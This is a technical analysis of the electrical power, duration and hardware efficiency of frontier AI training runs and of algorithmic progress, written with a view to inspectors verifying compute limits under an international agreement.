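If run length grows by 15 percent a year, the middle of EPRI's assumed range, runs would last about 200 days by 2030. EPRI attributes the slower growth partly to competition, because companies such as Meta and Google have felt great pressure to keep up with OpenAI and have released new models every couple of months.

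Very large runs may eventually need more time because using more chips means moving more data between them. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, a run above 2×10^28 FLOP cannot use its hardware efficiently if it has to finish within three months. That is 40 times the reference run and about 20 times GPT-6 Astra. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will reach that size in about two years.

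### Do developers follow the model?

In 2023, students from a Harvard AI safety group tested the model as part of a mentorship programme with Epoch AI. They assembled 746 training runs from Epoch AI's datasets, but most had no recorded duration, and only 95 were usable. The longest lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. That run exceeded only the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months at the growth rates they used.

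Developers' actual decisions fitted the model poorly. A developer trying to get the most compute per dollar would buy up-to-date chips, but the average run used a chip released two and a half years earlier, which roughly halved the speed per dollar. For runs above 10^20 FLOP, the average chip was three years old. The model also implies that longer runs should use worse hardware than shorter runs from the same year, because the longer runs had to start earlier. The students found no such relationship except in 2016, for which they had four data points. People associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told them that hardware improves in jumps too unpredictable to plan around.

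The students also found that compute per dollar rose steeply with duration, and inferred that developers could have got more for their money by training longer. This evidence is weaker because the students charged each run the full purchase price of its chips, so a run that lasted twice as long on the same chips automatically delivered twice the compute per dollar. A company that uses its chips for other work after a run doesn't get this gain.

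The students themselves criticised the model for ignoring this later use of the chips. They added that a new generation of chips appears only every one to two years, so postponing a three-month run by a few weeks usually gets a developer no better hardware. They were more than 95 percent confident that the model did not describe how developers had chosen durations in the past, and 85 percent confident that it would not do so in the future. They still considered its upper limits plausible. Their own rough estimate, based on the data alone, was that runs before 2030 would last at most about six months.

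In its reply, Epoch AI accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. It still defended the argument as an upper limit, and expected a maximum of around a year to hold while hardware and algorithms kept improving at their recent pace. The two sides disagreed much more about how developers decide when to stop than about how long runs would get.

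Later evidence weakens two of the students' findings. Epoch AI's list now includes two runs well over six months. OpenAI Five, which learned to play a video game, trained for 296 days, and DreamerV3, another game-playing system, trained for 272. Both also exceeded the 8.6-month optimum, although neither was a language model and DreamerV3 used very little compute. And some developers train on the newest hardware. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on 2,048 new B300 chips. The model's developers expected more failures because they were among the first to use these chips at scale. GPT-6 Astra's Blackwell chips were also recent.

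### When low power matters more than speed

The model maximises compute per dollar, but a developer might be short of power instead of money. The derivation is the same, except that g now measures growth in computing speed per watt. EPRI reports that the energy efficiency of AI chips has improved by 26 to 40 percent a year. If nothing else improved, the best duration would be 3.0 to 4.3 years. With methods also improving threefold a year, it would be 8.4 to 9.0 months, almost the same as before, because methods contribute most of the growth.

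A run can physically last longer than this limit. A developer can train for three years on 20 MW and reach its 5×10^26 FLOP, but the model will be out of date by the time it is finished. If methods improve threefold a year and the run cannot adopt the improvements, it finishes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times behind in effective compute. A rival using the methods available by then could match the result with about 1.9×10^25 FLOP, slightly less than GPT-4 used.

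If the rival trained for 100 days and finished on the same date as the three-year run, its own methods would be 100 days old and its advantage would be about a factor of 20. A one-year run would end only a factor of 3 behind the latest methods. These gaps depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. At Gundlach's estimate of 1.6 times a year, the three-year run would end only a factor of 4 behind.

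A slow run also delays what the developer learns. If its only cluster is busy for three years, it gets one result in that time, and if it discovers halfway through that an early mistake has spoiled the model, it has lost a year and a half. By Lee's calculation, Microsoft's Atlanta site could repeat GPT-4's run 23 times a month, so a company with a similar site can try many ideas and discard the failures.

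While methods are improving this fast, a developer can reduce its power draw more by delaying a run than by stretching it. Take a developer that has H100s, needs a model as capable as the reference run would produce today, and can wait three years for it. It could start now and draw 20 MW for all three years. Or it could wait about two years and one month, until better methods had cut the necessary compute tenfold, and then train for 11 months at a little under 7 MW. Delaying works only if the developer can get the improved methods from publications or its own research.

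An agreement that slowed AI development would make longer runs useful. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives one year as the likely maximum under current conditions, but allows for longer runs if developers expect slower progress or slower growth in investment. If methods improved by 1.3 times a year instead of 3, and hardware still improved by 1.35 times a year, the best duration would be 21 months. If methods stopped improving, it would be 3.3 years. If hardware stopped improving too, g would be zero and the model would set no limit, so the length of a run would depend only on chip wear and how long the developer was willing to wait.

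Commercial developers finish training runs in about 100 days because they have rivals and because their methods go out of date. A developer breaking an agreement that everyone else observed would face less of both pressures, so inspectors cannot assume its run would be as short. Extending the reference run from 8.6 months to 3.3 years lowers the peak power it needs from 84 MW to 18 MW.

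## How much efficient hardware lowers the power

Stretching the reference run spreads the same 527 GWh over more days. More efficient hardware reduces the energy itself, so it lowers peak power without making the run any longer. The amount of training a site gets from each joule is

useful FLOP per joule = chip efficiency × utilisation ÷ (IT overhead × PUE)

Chip efficiency is a chip's rated FLOP/s divided by its own power draw. It depends on the number format, because a chip works faster on numbers with fewer bits. IT overhead is a site's IT power divided by the power of its AI chips alone.

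An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s on 700 watts, or 1.41 trillion FLOP per joule. Utilisation of 40 percent reduces that to 565 billion. The reference run needs 1.25 kW of IT power per chip, 1.79 times the chip's own draw, and has a PUE of 1.2. Dividing 565 billion by 1.79 and then by 1.2 gives 264 billion useful FLOP per joule, the efficiency used to calculate the 220 MW for a 100-day run.

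| Factor | Reference run | Limit | Largest possible cut in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip efficiency | 1.41 trillion FLOP per joule | set by physics | 50 to 1,000 times |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit or 4-bit | 2 times at 8-bit, about 5 times at 4-bit |
| IT overhead | 1.79 | 1 | 1.8 times |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 times |
| Utilisation | 40% | 100% | 2.5 times |

Eliminating IT overhead, lowering PUE to 1 and raising utilisation to 100% would together cut power by a factor of 5.4. The reference run would still need 41 MW to finish in 100 days on H100s. Any further reduction has to come from more efficient chips or lower-precision arithmetic.

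### Progress in chips

EPRI cites two estimates of how fast chips' energy efficiency improves. Hobbhahn and colleagues found a rise of 26 percent a year (interval 23 to 29 percent) across more than 47 GPUs from 2010 to 2023. Epoch AI found 40 percent a year (interval 30 to 60 percent) for nine widely used AI chips since 2019. The larger sample gives a firmer estimate but may be less representative of the chips frontier developers buy. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) describes the faster trend as a doubling every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly 40 percent. Both rates fit the longer history, in which the energy efficiency of computers grew by 55 percent a year from 1950 to 2000 and has grown by about 30 percent a year since.

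These trends describe chips' rated specifications. Epoch AI compiles its database of more than 180 AI chips mainly from manufacturers' data sheets, which list the rated speed and the thermal design power, the heat that a chip's cooling has to remove. Data on whole sites offer a rough check. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months, a factor of 2.3 a year. Dividing the first factor by the second implies that computing capacity per watt grew by 43 percent a year. The two records do not always belong to the same site, so this is loose evidence, but it favours the faster trend.

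Efficiency gains vary between chip generations. Nvidia's B200 draws 1,000 watts, 300 more than the H100, and EPRI calculates that it does about 62 percent more computation per watt. The B200 began shipping two years after the H100, so the gain is 27 percent a year. Google's TPU v6 AI chip is 67 percent more efficient than the TPU v5e, released 13 months earlier. The gain from the A100 to the H100 was larger than the gain from the H100 to the B200, at least for whole clusters. An H100 cluster at 1.5 kW per chip has about 1.9 times the rated speed per watt of GPT-4's cluster, whose 25,000 A100s needed 22 MW, or 0.88 kW each.

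### Sites compared

Dividing a site's IT power by its H100-equivalents gives the power today's hardware needs per unit of computing capacity, including the power for servers and the network that a chip's data sheet leaves out. The last column of the table applies each result to the 100-day reference run, assuming 40 percent utilisation and a PUE of 1.2 throughout.

| Site and main chip | H100-equivalents | IT power | IT power per H100-equivalent | Peak power of reference run |
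|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference cluster (H100) | 146,000 | 183 MW | 1.25 kW | 220 MW |
| Abilene (Nvidia Blackwell) | 1,000,000 | 824 MW | 0.82 kW | 144 MW |
| Colossus 2 (Nvidia B200 and B300) | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 0.85 kW | 149 MW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon Trainium) | 820,000 | 1,037 MW | 1.3 kW | 220 MW |
| Horinger (Huawei Ascend 910C) | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2.1 kW | 368 MW |
| Horinger, planned building (Huawei Ascend 950) | 37,000 | 135 MW | 3.6 kW | 640 MW |

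The results for the two Nvidia sites are similar. On their hardware, the reference run needs about a third less power than on H100s, less of a saving than the 62 percent gain in chip efficiency would suggest. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses SpaceX's stock-market filing as well as satellite images, so its power figure is better supported than most. To calculate the site's computing capacity, it counts each chip as about 2.5 H100s, slightly above the 2.3 implied by the B200's rated speed. At 2.3, the site would need 0.94 kW per H100-equivalent.

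The New Carlisle figure is the roughest, because the capacity is a projection for June 2026 and the power is an estimate for November. It suggests the Amazon chips there are about as efficient as the H100. Amazon compares its chips mainly on cost, but a chip can be cheaper for the same work without using less energy. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* quotes the company as saying that Trainium3, which started shipping in 2026, offers 30 to 40 percent better price performance.

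Nvidia claims that its next hardware generation, Rubin, delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, according to Epoch AI. If that held for training, the reference run would need about 28 MW. The claim probably does not hold for training, since two years of progress at 40 percent a year would only double efficiency. Nvidia also once described the B200 as 25 times more efficient than the H100, but EPRI notes that this applied to specific inference workloads. For large training runs, which developers tune carefully for speed, EPRI recommends comparing peak ratings instead.

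### Shorter numbers

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so a chip has room for more of them. Shorter numbers also take less energy to fetch from memory. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI gives the B300 a peak of 13,500 trillion FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a B300 equals 2.5 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. If so, the B300's 4-bit rating is about 5.4 times its 16-bit rating.

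Training is hard to do entirely in short numbers because it makes very small corrections to the parameters. A common 8-bit format can represent 1 and 1.125 but nothing in between, so if a parameter equals 1 and the correction is 0.001, the sum rounds back to 1 and the correction is lost. Developers therefore keep a precise copy of every parameter, which accounts for some of the 16 bytes per parameter in the usual recipe. They use 8-bit numbers for the large multiplications that make up most of the computation and longer numbers for the steps that are more sensitive to rounding.

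This mixture limits the gain. If the large multiplications take 80 percent of the time in a 16-bit run, doubling their speed shortens each step to 60 percent of its original length and makes the run 1.67 times as fast. Making them 5.4 times as fast shortens each step to 35 percent and makes the run 2.9 times as fast. As the multiplications get faster, the rest of the work takes up a larger share of each step.

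Shorter number formats have larger rounding errors. The usual 4-bit format has only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Software compensates by giving each small group of numbers a shared scaling factor, which has to be calculated and stored. If rounding makes a model learn less from each step, training takes more steps and therefore more compute. A chip's 4-bit rating is therefore a poor guide to its training power unless the developer has shown that it can train a large model in 4-bit arithmetic.

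Developers have adopted 8-bit training gradually. When EPRI published its white paper in August 2025, most recent models still used 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek and Nvidia had each trained a model at least partly in 8-bit. EPRI doubts that developers will get the full doubling, because shorter numbers may make training less effective or reduce utilisation.

xAI may have trained Grok 4 largely in 8-bit numbers, at an estimated 565 trillion useful FLOP/s per H100, which is 1.43 times the speed assumed for the reference run. In theory, 8-bit training would cut the reference run's power from 220 MW to 110 MW, but at Grok 4's speed the run would need about 154 MW. That figure is rough because the estimates behind it are uncertain.

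A compute budget counts operations regardless of how many bits each number has. Two runs of 5×10^26 FLOP may therefore use considerably different amounts of energy, and an inspector who converts a power reading into FLOP has to assume a number format. At a site full of H100s, an inspector who assumes 16-bit numbers when the developer used 8-bit ones could underestimate the compute by up to a factor of two.

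### Servers, cooling and idle time

Eight H100s share a server that draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 watts per chip, according to EPRI. The rest of the cluster brings the total to about 1,500 watts per chip. Newer hardware has much the same overhead. SpaceX's filing gives 210 MW for the first 110,000 GB200 chips at Colossus 2, which Epoch AI interprets as server power. That is about 1,900 watts per chip. If each chip draws the B200's 1,000 watts, the rest of the server nearly doubles the power per chip, as it does for the H100. Network switches and other computing equipment add another 14 percent, based on Epoch AI's figure of 239 MW for the cluster's total IT power.

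Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use about 40 percent of the power in frontier data centers at peak, so it multiplies the rated power of all the chips by 2.5 to estimate the world's total AI power capacity. The H100 cluster is slightly better, with a multiple of 2.1. Some of the overhead is unavoidable, because chips need memory, processors to feed them data and a network to exchange results. EPRI finds no clear sign that the overhead will fall in future generations. Eliminating it altogether would lower the power only as much as two to three years of normal progress in chips.

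Cooling has improved much more, so it has less room left to improve. The average PUE of data centers fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022, and modern AI sites have PUEs between 1.1 and 1.3. A PUE of 1.1 instead of 1.2 would save the reference run 18 MW, and the theoretical minimum of 1 would save 37 MW. Mytton points out that the big improvements came from moving computers out of inefficient company server rooms into modern data centers. AI developers already start in modern data centers, so they cannot make that gain.

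Google claims an average PUE of 1.1 for its data centers, according to EPRI. Such figures are usually averages over a year, but the grid connection has to supply the cooling plant on the hottest day. This may be why Epoch AI uses higher ratios for capacity. Across the 99 AI data centers it tracks, total power capacity exceeds IT capacity by 20 to 50 percent. Together they have 20.4 GW of total capacity and 15.7 GW of IT capacity, a ratio of 1.3. At that ratio, the reference run would need 237 MW.

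Utilisation has the most room to improve of the three in theory, though nobody can reach 100 percent. At 50 percent, the reference run would need 117,000 chips and 175 MW. Higher utilisation saves power because chips still use a lot of power while waiting. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers already draw about 70 percent of their rated power on average, so keeping them busier would add little to their consumption and nothing to the site's peak. EPRI found no statistically significant trend in utilisation and left utilisation out of its forecast. It tends to rise with better software and fall as clusters get larger.

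### How older manufacturing enlarges the footprint

Huawei's data center at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. It needs about two and a half times as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye estimated an IT capacity of 286 MW for four buildings by identifying the cooling units in satellite images and calculating how much heat they could remove. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses a reported occupancy of about 76 percent to adjust such capacities for empty racks, and gives 170 MW for the three buildings in operation.

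The buildings hold an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, and use about 1.5 kW of IT power per chip. A chip at Colossus 2 uses about 2.2 kW but is roughly three times as fast as a 910C. This comparison is uncertain because the number of Ascend chips is uncertain. Cottier and Bye's 90 percent interval for the Ascend site's capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which at 170 MW gives 1.2 to 4.7 kW per H100-equivalent.

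However, the specifications of single systems support the central estimate. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs with Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Huawei's system has almost twice the computing speed but draws 4.1 times the power, so it uses 2.5 times as much energy per FLOP. Tom's Hardware lists 559 kW for Huawei's system and 145 kW for Nvidia's, and puts the ratio of energy per FLOP at about 2.3.

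Manufacturing accounts for part of this gap. Every operation on a chip switches transistors and charges the wires between them, which takes less energy when the transistors are smaller and the wires are shorter. According to Patel and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most 910B and 910C chips on an older process called 7-nanometre, a label for the generation rather than a measured size. The network accounts for another part. Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them across 16 racks, using 6,912 optical transceivers, devices that turn electrical signals into light and back.

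Chips from China's own manufacturers may be less efficient. US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, on 5-nanometre-equivalent or older processes until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for Rubin.

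Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC than the 910C did. Huawei probably made its computing parts smaller because large chips are more likely to contain a defect, especially on a less mature process. The 950 is about half as fast as an H100, while the 910C is 0.76 times as fast. Epoch AI expects a building for the new chips to open at Horinger in early 2028, adding 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW of IT power. If the building's cooling capacity reflects the power the chips will draw, each H100-equivalent will use 3.6 kW, over four times as much as at Colossus 2.

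The reference run would need about 192,000 of Huawei's current 910C chips and 368 MW, or about 290,000 Ascend 950 chips and 640 MW. Both estimates assume 40 percent utilisation, which may be too high, since Epoch AI considers Huawei's software much less mature than Nvidia's. At 30 percent, the 910C run would need 490 MW. A state that has to rely on older manufacturing therefore has a larger minimum footprint than one that can buy the best chips, and the same power reading implies a smaller run in that state.

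### Running chips below full power

An operator can limit the power of each chip, which then lowers its clock speed to stay within the limit. A slower chip uses less power because its transistors switch less often and can run at a lower voltage. The energy per switch is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, so in the ideal case, where voltage falls in proportion to speed, power falls with the cube of speed. In that case, a chip at 80 percent speed draws 51 percent of its full power and uses 36 percent less energy per FLOP.

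The saving for the whole site is much smaller because the servers and the network still draw their full power, which is 550 watts of IT power per chip in the reference cluster. The table applies the ideal cube law to the H100's 700 watts, keeps the 550 watts fixed and adds enough chips to finish in 100 days.

| Clock speed | Power per chip alone | Chips needed | Peak power of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
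| 100% | 700 W | 146,000 | 220 MW |
| 90% | 510 W | 162,000 | 207 MW |
| 80% | 358 W | 183,000 | 199 MW |
| 73% | 272 W | 200,000 | 198 MW |
| 60% | 151 W | 244,000 | 205 MW |
| 50% | 88 W | 292,000 | 224 MW |

Under these assumptions, a developer can cut power by at most 10 percent, and doing so takes 37 percent more chips. At half speed, the extra servers use more power than the slower chips save. Slowing the chips from full speed to 80 percent saves about 20 MW but takes 37,000 more H100s, which would cost nearly $700 million at the second-hand price of $18,500 each.

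Real chips depart from the cube law in both directions. The saving is smaller because transistors leak some current even when they are not switching, memory needs power at any clock speed, and the voltage cannot fall below what the circuits need to work. But chips lose no time by running more slowly while they wait for data, so a training run may slow down less than its chips do. The servers themselves may also use a little less power when the chips are less busy.

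A developer could accept a longer run instead of buying more chips. With 146,000 H100s at 80 percent speed, the reference run would take 125 days and need 159 MW. With fewer chips at full speed, a 125-day run would need 175 MW. Running the chips slower again saves 9 percent of the energy, but most of the drop from 220 MW comes from the extra 25 days.

Limiting chip power can also lower peak power without much effect on the average. Epoch AI reports that AI data centers typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, partly because of idle time and maintenance. If an operator could hold the reference run at three quarters of its rated draw throughout, the site would need a connection of only 165 MW. This would probably slow the run somewhat, because the chips all calculate at the same time, drawing a lot of power, and then all exchange results, drawing less. A limit set at the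 average would slow the calculating phase.

### How long efficiency alone would take

Cutting the power of the 100-day reference run from 220 MW to 10 MW with the same compute budget requires a 22-fold gain in useful FLOP per joule. The number of years needed is the logarithm of 22 divided by the logarithm of the annual growth factor. The years in the table start from late 2022, when the H100 began shipping.

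| Annual improvement | Basis | Years to 10 MW | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 47 GPUs, 2010 to 2023 | 13.4 | 2036 |
| 33% | EPRI's low assumption | 10.8 | 2033 |
| 40% | nine leading AI chips | 9.2 | about the start of 2032 |
| 52% | EPRI's high assumption | 7.4 | 2030 |

EPRI's rate of 33 percent a year is the average of the two measured trends. Its 52 percent rate adds a doubling from the switch to 8-bit numbers, spread over five years. A developer can make that switch only once, so the higher rate should not continue beyond five years unless something similar follows, such as successful 4-bit training. At 52 percent for five years and 33 percent after that, the reduction would take 8.5 years, until 2031. The Blackwell sites suggest that progress is slower than even the 33 percent rate. They would need about 145 to 150 MW for the reference run, whereas two years at 33 percent should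 have lowered the power to about 124 MW.

A fixed limit on a site's power allows more computation every year as hardware becomes more efficient. A 50 MW site using H100s can complete 1.1×10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If efficiency improved by 33 percent a year for ten years, the site could complete 2×10^27 FLOP in the same time, four times the reference run. As hardware improved, the parties to an agreement would have to either lower the limit or define it in FLOP and revise the conversion to megawatts.

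Physics does not prevent a 22-fold gain. In 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated that the present type of microprocessor could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient, with a median of 200, according to EPRI. If the rest of the site improved in step with the chips, the reference run would need 4.4 MW after a 50-fold gain, 1.1 MW after a 200-fold gain and 0.2 MW after a 1,000-fold gain. EPRI calculates that chips would take 10 years to become 50 times more efficient if they improved by 50 percent a year, and 15 years at 30 percent. Progress may slow well before it reaches a limit, as it did around 2000, when the doubling time for computers' energy efficiency lengthened from 1.6 years to 2.6.

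## How the compute budget itself moves

Most of the calculations so far have fixed the compute budget at 5×10^26 FLOP. That suits an inspector checking whether anyone has carried out a run of that size. An inspector concerned with what the finished model can do needs a different calculation, because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

If the compute budget is fixed and hardware improves by 33 percent a year, the 100-day reference run takes nearly 11 years to fall from 220 MW to 10 MW. If the capability is fixed instead, the budget shrinks as well:

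power after t years = power today ÷ (a × h)^t

Here a is the factor by which the necessary compute falls each year, and h is the factor by which useful FLOP per joule grows each year. The usual estimate for a is 3. Multiplying it by an h of 1.33 gives about 4, so the power needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year and would drop from 220 MW to 10 MW in 2.2 years.

The reference run is the same size as the one for Grok 4, which xAI released 17 months ago. If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could now match Grok 4 with just over 10^26 FLOP. A 100-day run with that much compute needs 46 MW on H100s, or about 31 MW on the Blackwell hardware at Abilene and Colossus 2.

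### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The threefold estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. Each result measures a model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next word. They started from a known scaling law:

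loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The other letters are constants. More parameters and more data both reduce the loss, but never below E.

To account for progress over time, Ho and colleagues multiplied the number of parameters (N) and the amount of data (D) by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication. In the equation, a newer model then behaves as if it had more parameters and data than it does. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two factors' growth rates.

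The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which is a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95 percent interval was about 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Epoch AI has since recalculated the study's estimate with updated data and now gives a much wider interval, 1.5 to 64 times a year. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out later improvements such as training models to reason before they answer.

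Loss on old text collections is also a poor guide to what a current model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. Developers' models soon score close to 100 percent on any single test, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

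where k is the gain from using more compute with the same training recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation includes models of several sizes with the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

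This estimate depends heavily on k. The three Llama generations taken separately give yearly factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full uncertainty range is 1 to 50.

### Why the estimates differ

The table shows how the main estimates would affect the reference run if hardware also improved by 33 percent a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for a given capability | Years from 220 MW to 10 MW |
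|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models, fixed data | 1.6 times | 4.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 2.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1.5 |
| Epoch AI, best guess in February 2026 | 10 times | 1.2 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 1.0 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 0.7 |

Part of the disagreement is about whether small runs benefit as much as large ones. The 2024 method implies that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain by switching individual innovations on and off in small models. They found a combined gain of less than 10 times. They estimated from other researchers' results that the innovations they did not test added less than another factor of 10.

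They then compared transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. When they extrapolated this to 2023 compute levels, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Most of it came from the transformer and a better balance between parameters and data, both of which help large runs more than small ones.

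If better methods help more at larger scale, a developer that shrinks its run also loses some of their benefit. Progress would also slow under an agreement that stopped compute from growing, since much of the measured gain came from applying a few good ideas at ever larger scale. The evidence for this is thin because, as Epoch AI points out, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and the results depend on extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP.

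Another dispute is about data. Gundlach's low figure of 1.6 times a year comes from a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s, with everyone using the same data. Gundlach's rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises the rate to about 2.2 times a year.

Some of the largest savings come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. But that 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

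The statistics are open to question too. The 2024 equation assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill showed that correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. MIRI's high figures rest on few models, because for each level of capability MIRI draws a line through only those that reached it with record-low compute. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that pair implies an improvement by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year.

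Central estimates for the whole field vary less than the table suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply halving times of 6 to 8 months, including a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and 2025 studies, now guesses tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Threefold is therefore a reasonable middle value for pretraining, but an inspector who treats it as the fastest plausible rate could badly overestimate how large a site to look for.

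### Two efficient models

The best-known case of a small footprint is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same rated speed but slower connections between chips. At 1.5 kW per chip, the cluster would have needed about 3 MW. The whole run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which is about 57 days on that cluster.

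DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the 6 × N × D rule gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP. That is about a twelfth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months earlier and which uses all its parameters for every token. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) instead compares chip-hours, 2.8 million for DeepSeek-V3 against 30.8 million for Llama, and judges DeepSeek-V3 to be as good or better.

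DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, though some commentators have doubted them. They imply that each chip averaged 343 trillion useful FLOP/s, or 35 percent of its 16-bit rating, which is normal. But a saving of more than tenfold is far too large for five months of average progress, which would give a factor of 1.6 at a threefold yearly rate. Much of the saving probably comes from the choice of Llama for comparison, because its simple design used more compute than the best methods of the time required.

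DeepSeek's most recent efficient model, from September 2026, uses up to 16 billion parameters per token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Its pretraining therefore took about 4.3×10^24 FLOP, which would need 1,260 H100s and 1.9 MW for 100 days. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released five months earlier, uses 49 billion parameters per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again* puts its training data at 33 trillion tokens. Its pretraining therefore took 9.7×10^24 FLOP, more than twice as much.

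In DeepSeek's own results, the smaller model scores higher than V4-Pro on only four of the 16 text benchmarks, though most of the gaps are small. DeepSeek still describes the two models' performance before post-training as fully on par. On a test of factual recall, the smaller model gets 42 percent, against 55 percent for V4-Pro. Better methods seem to have replaced compute more successfully in coding than in memorising facts.

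### Catching up with a moving frontier

These models show how little compute a developer needs to match an earlier frontier, and capabilities spread quickly. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects anything that appears at the frontier to be widely available within a year. Reaching the current frontier takes much more compute, because the leading developers use the same improved methods on larger clusters. DeepSeek acknowledges that V4.1-Flash trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

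A 10 MW site with H100s can complete 2.3×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about 1/44 of GPT-6 Astra's estimated budget. If the power needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year, the site could match GPT-6 Astra in 2.7 years. By then, methods would be 20 times as efficient. If the leading developers doubled their compute each year, roughly the pace from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra, they would also be using 6.6 times as much compute. Together, these gains would put them about 130 times ahead of the site in effective compute. If their compute grew at the long-term rate of fivefold a year, they would be 1,600 times ahead.

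Distillation does not remove this gap, because the distilled model has to learn from a more capable one. If an agreement stopped all frontier runs, developers could still distil existing models, but no stronger models would follow.

### Compute outside the final run

Matching a known result also requires fewer experiments than finding out how to achieve it. The DeepSeek-V3 figure leaves out all the earlier research and test runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much compute such work takes up at three companies.

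| Company and period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The exact shares are uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4.5, the largest OpenAI run of the period, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges put its cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of OpenAI's total.

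Denain and Wu warn that spending overstates experiments' share of FLOP, since chips do less useful work during experiments than in a carefully tuned final run. But spending is the better measure of physical footprint, because a rented chip takes up space and power capacity whether or not it is busy. At the ratios in the table, a programme that ended in the reference run would use 65 to 152 million chip-days. Completing it in one year would take 180,000 to 420,000 H100s and 270 to 630 MW, while the final run alone would need 60 MW if spread over the whole year. The programme's capacity would not all have to be in one place, since experiments can run separately.

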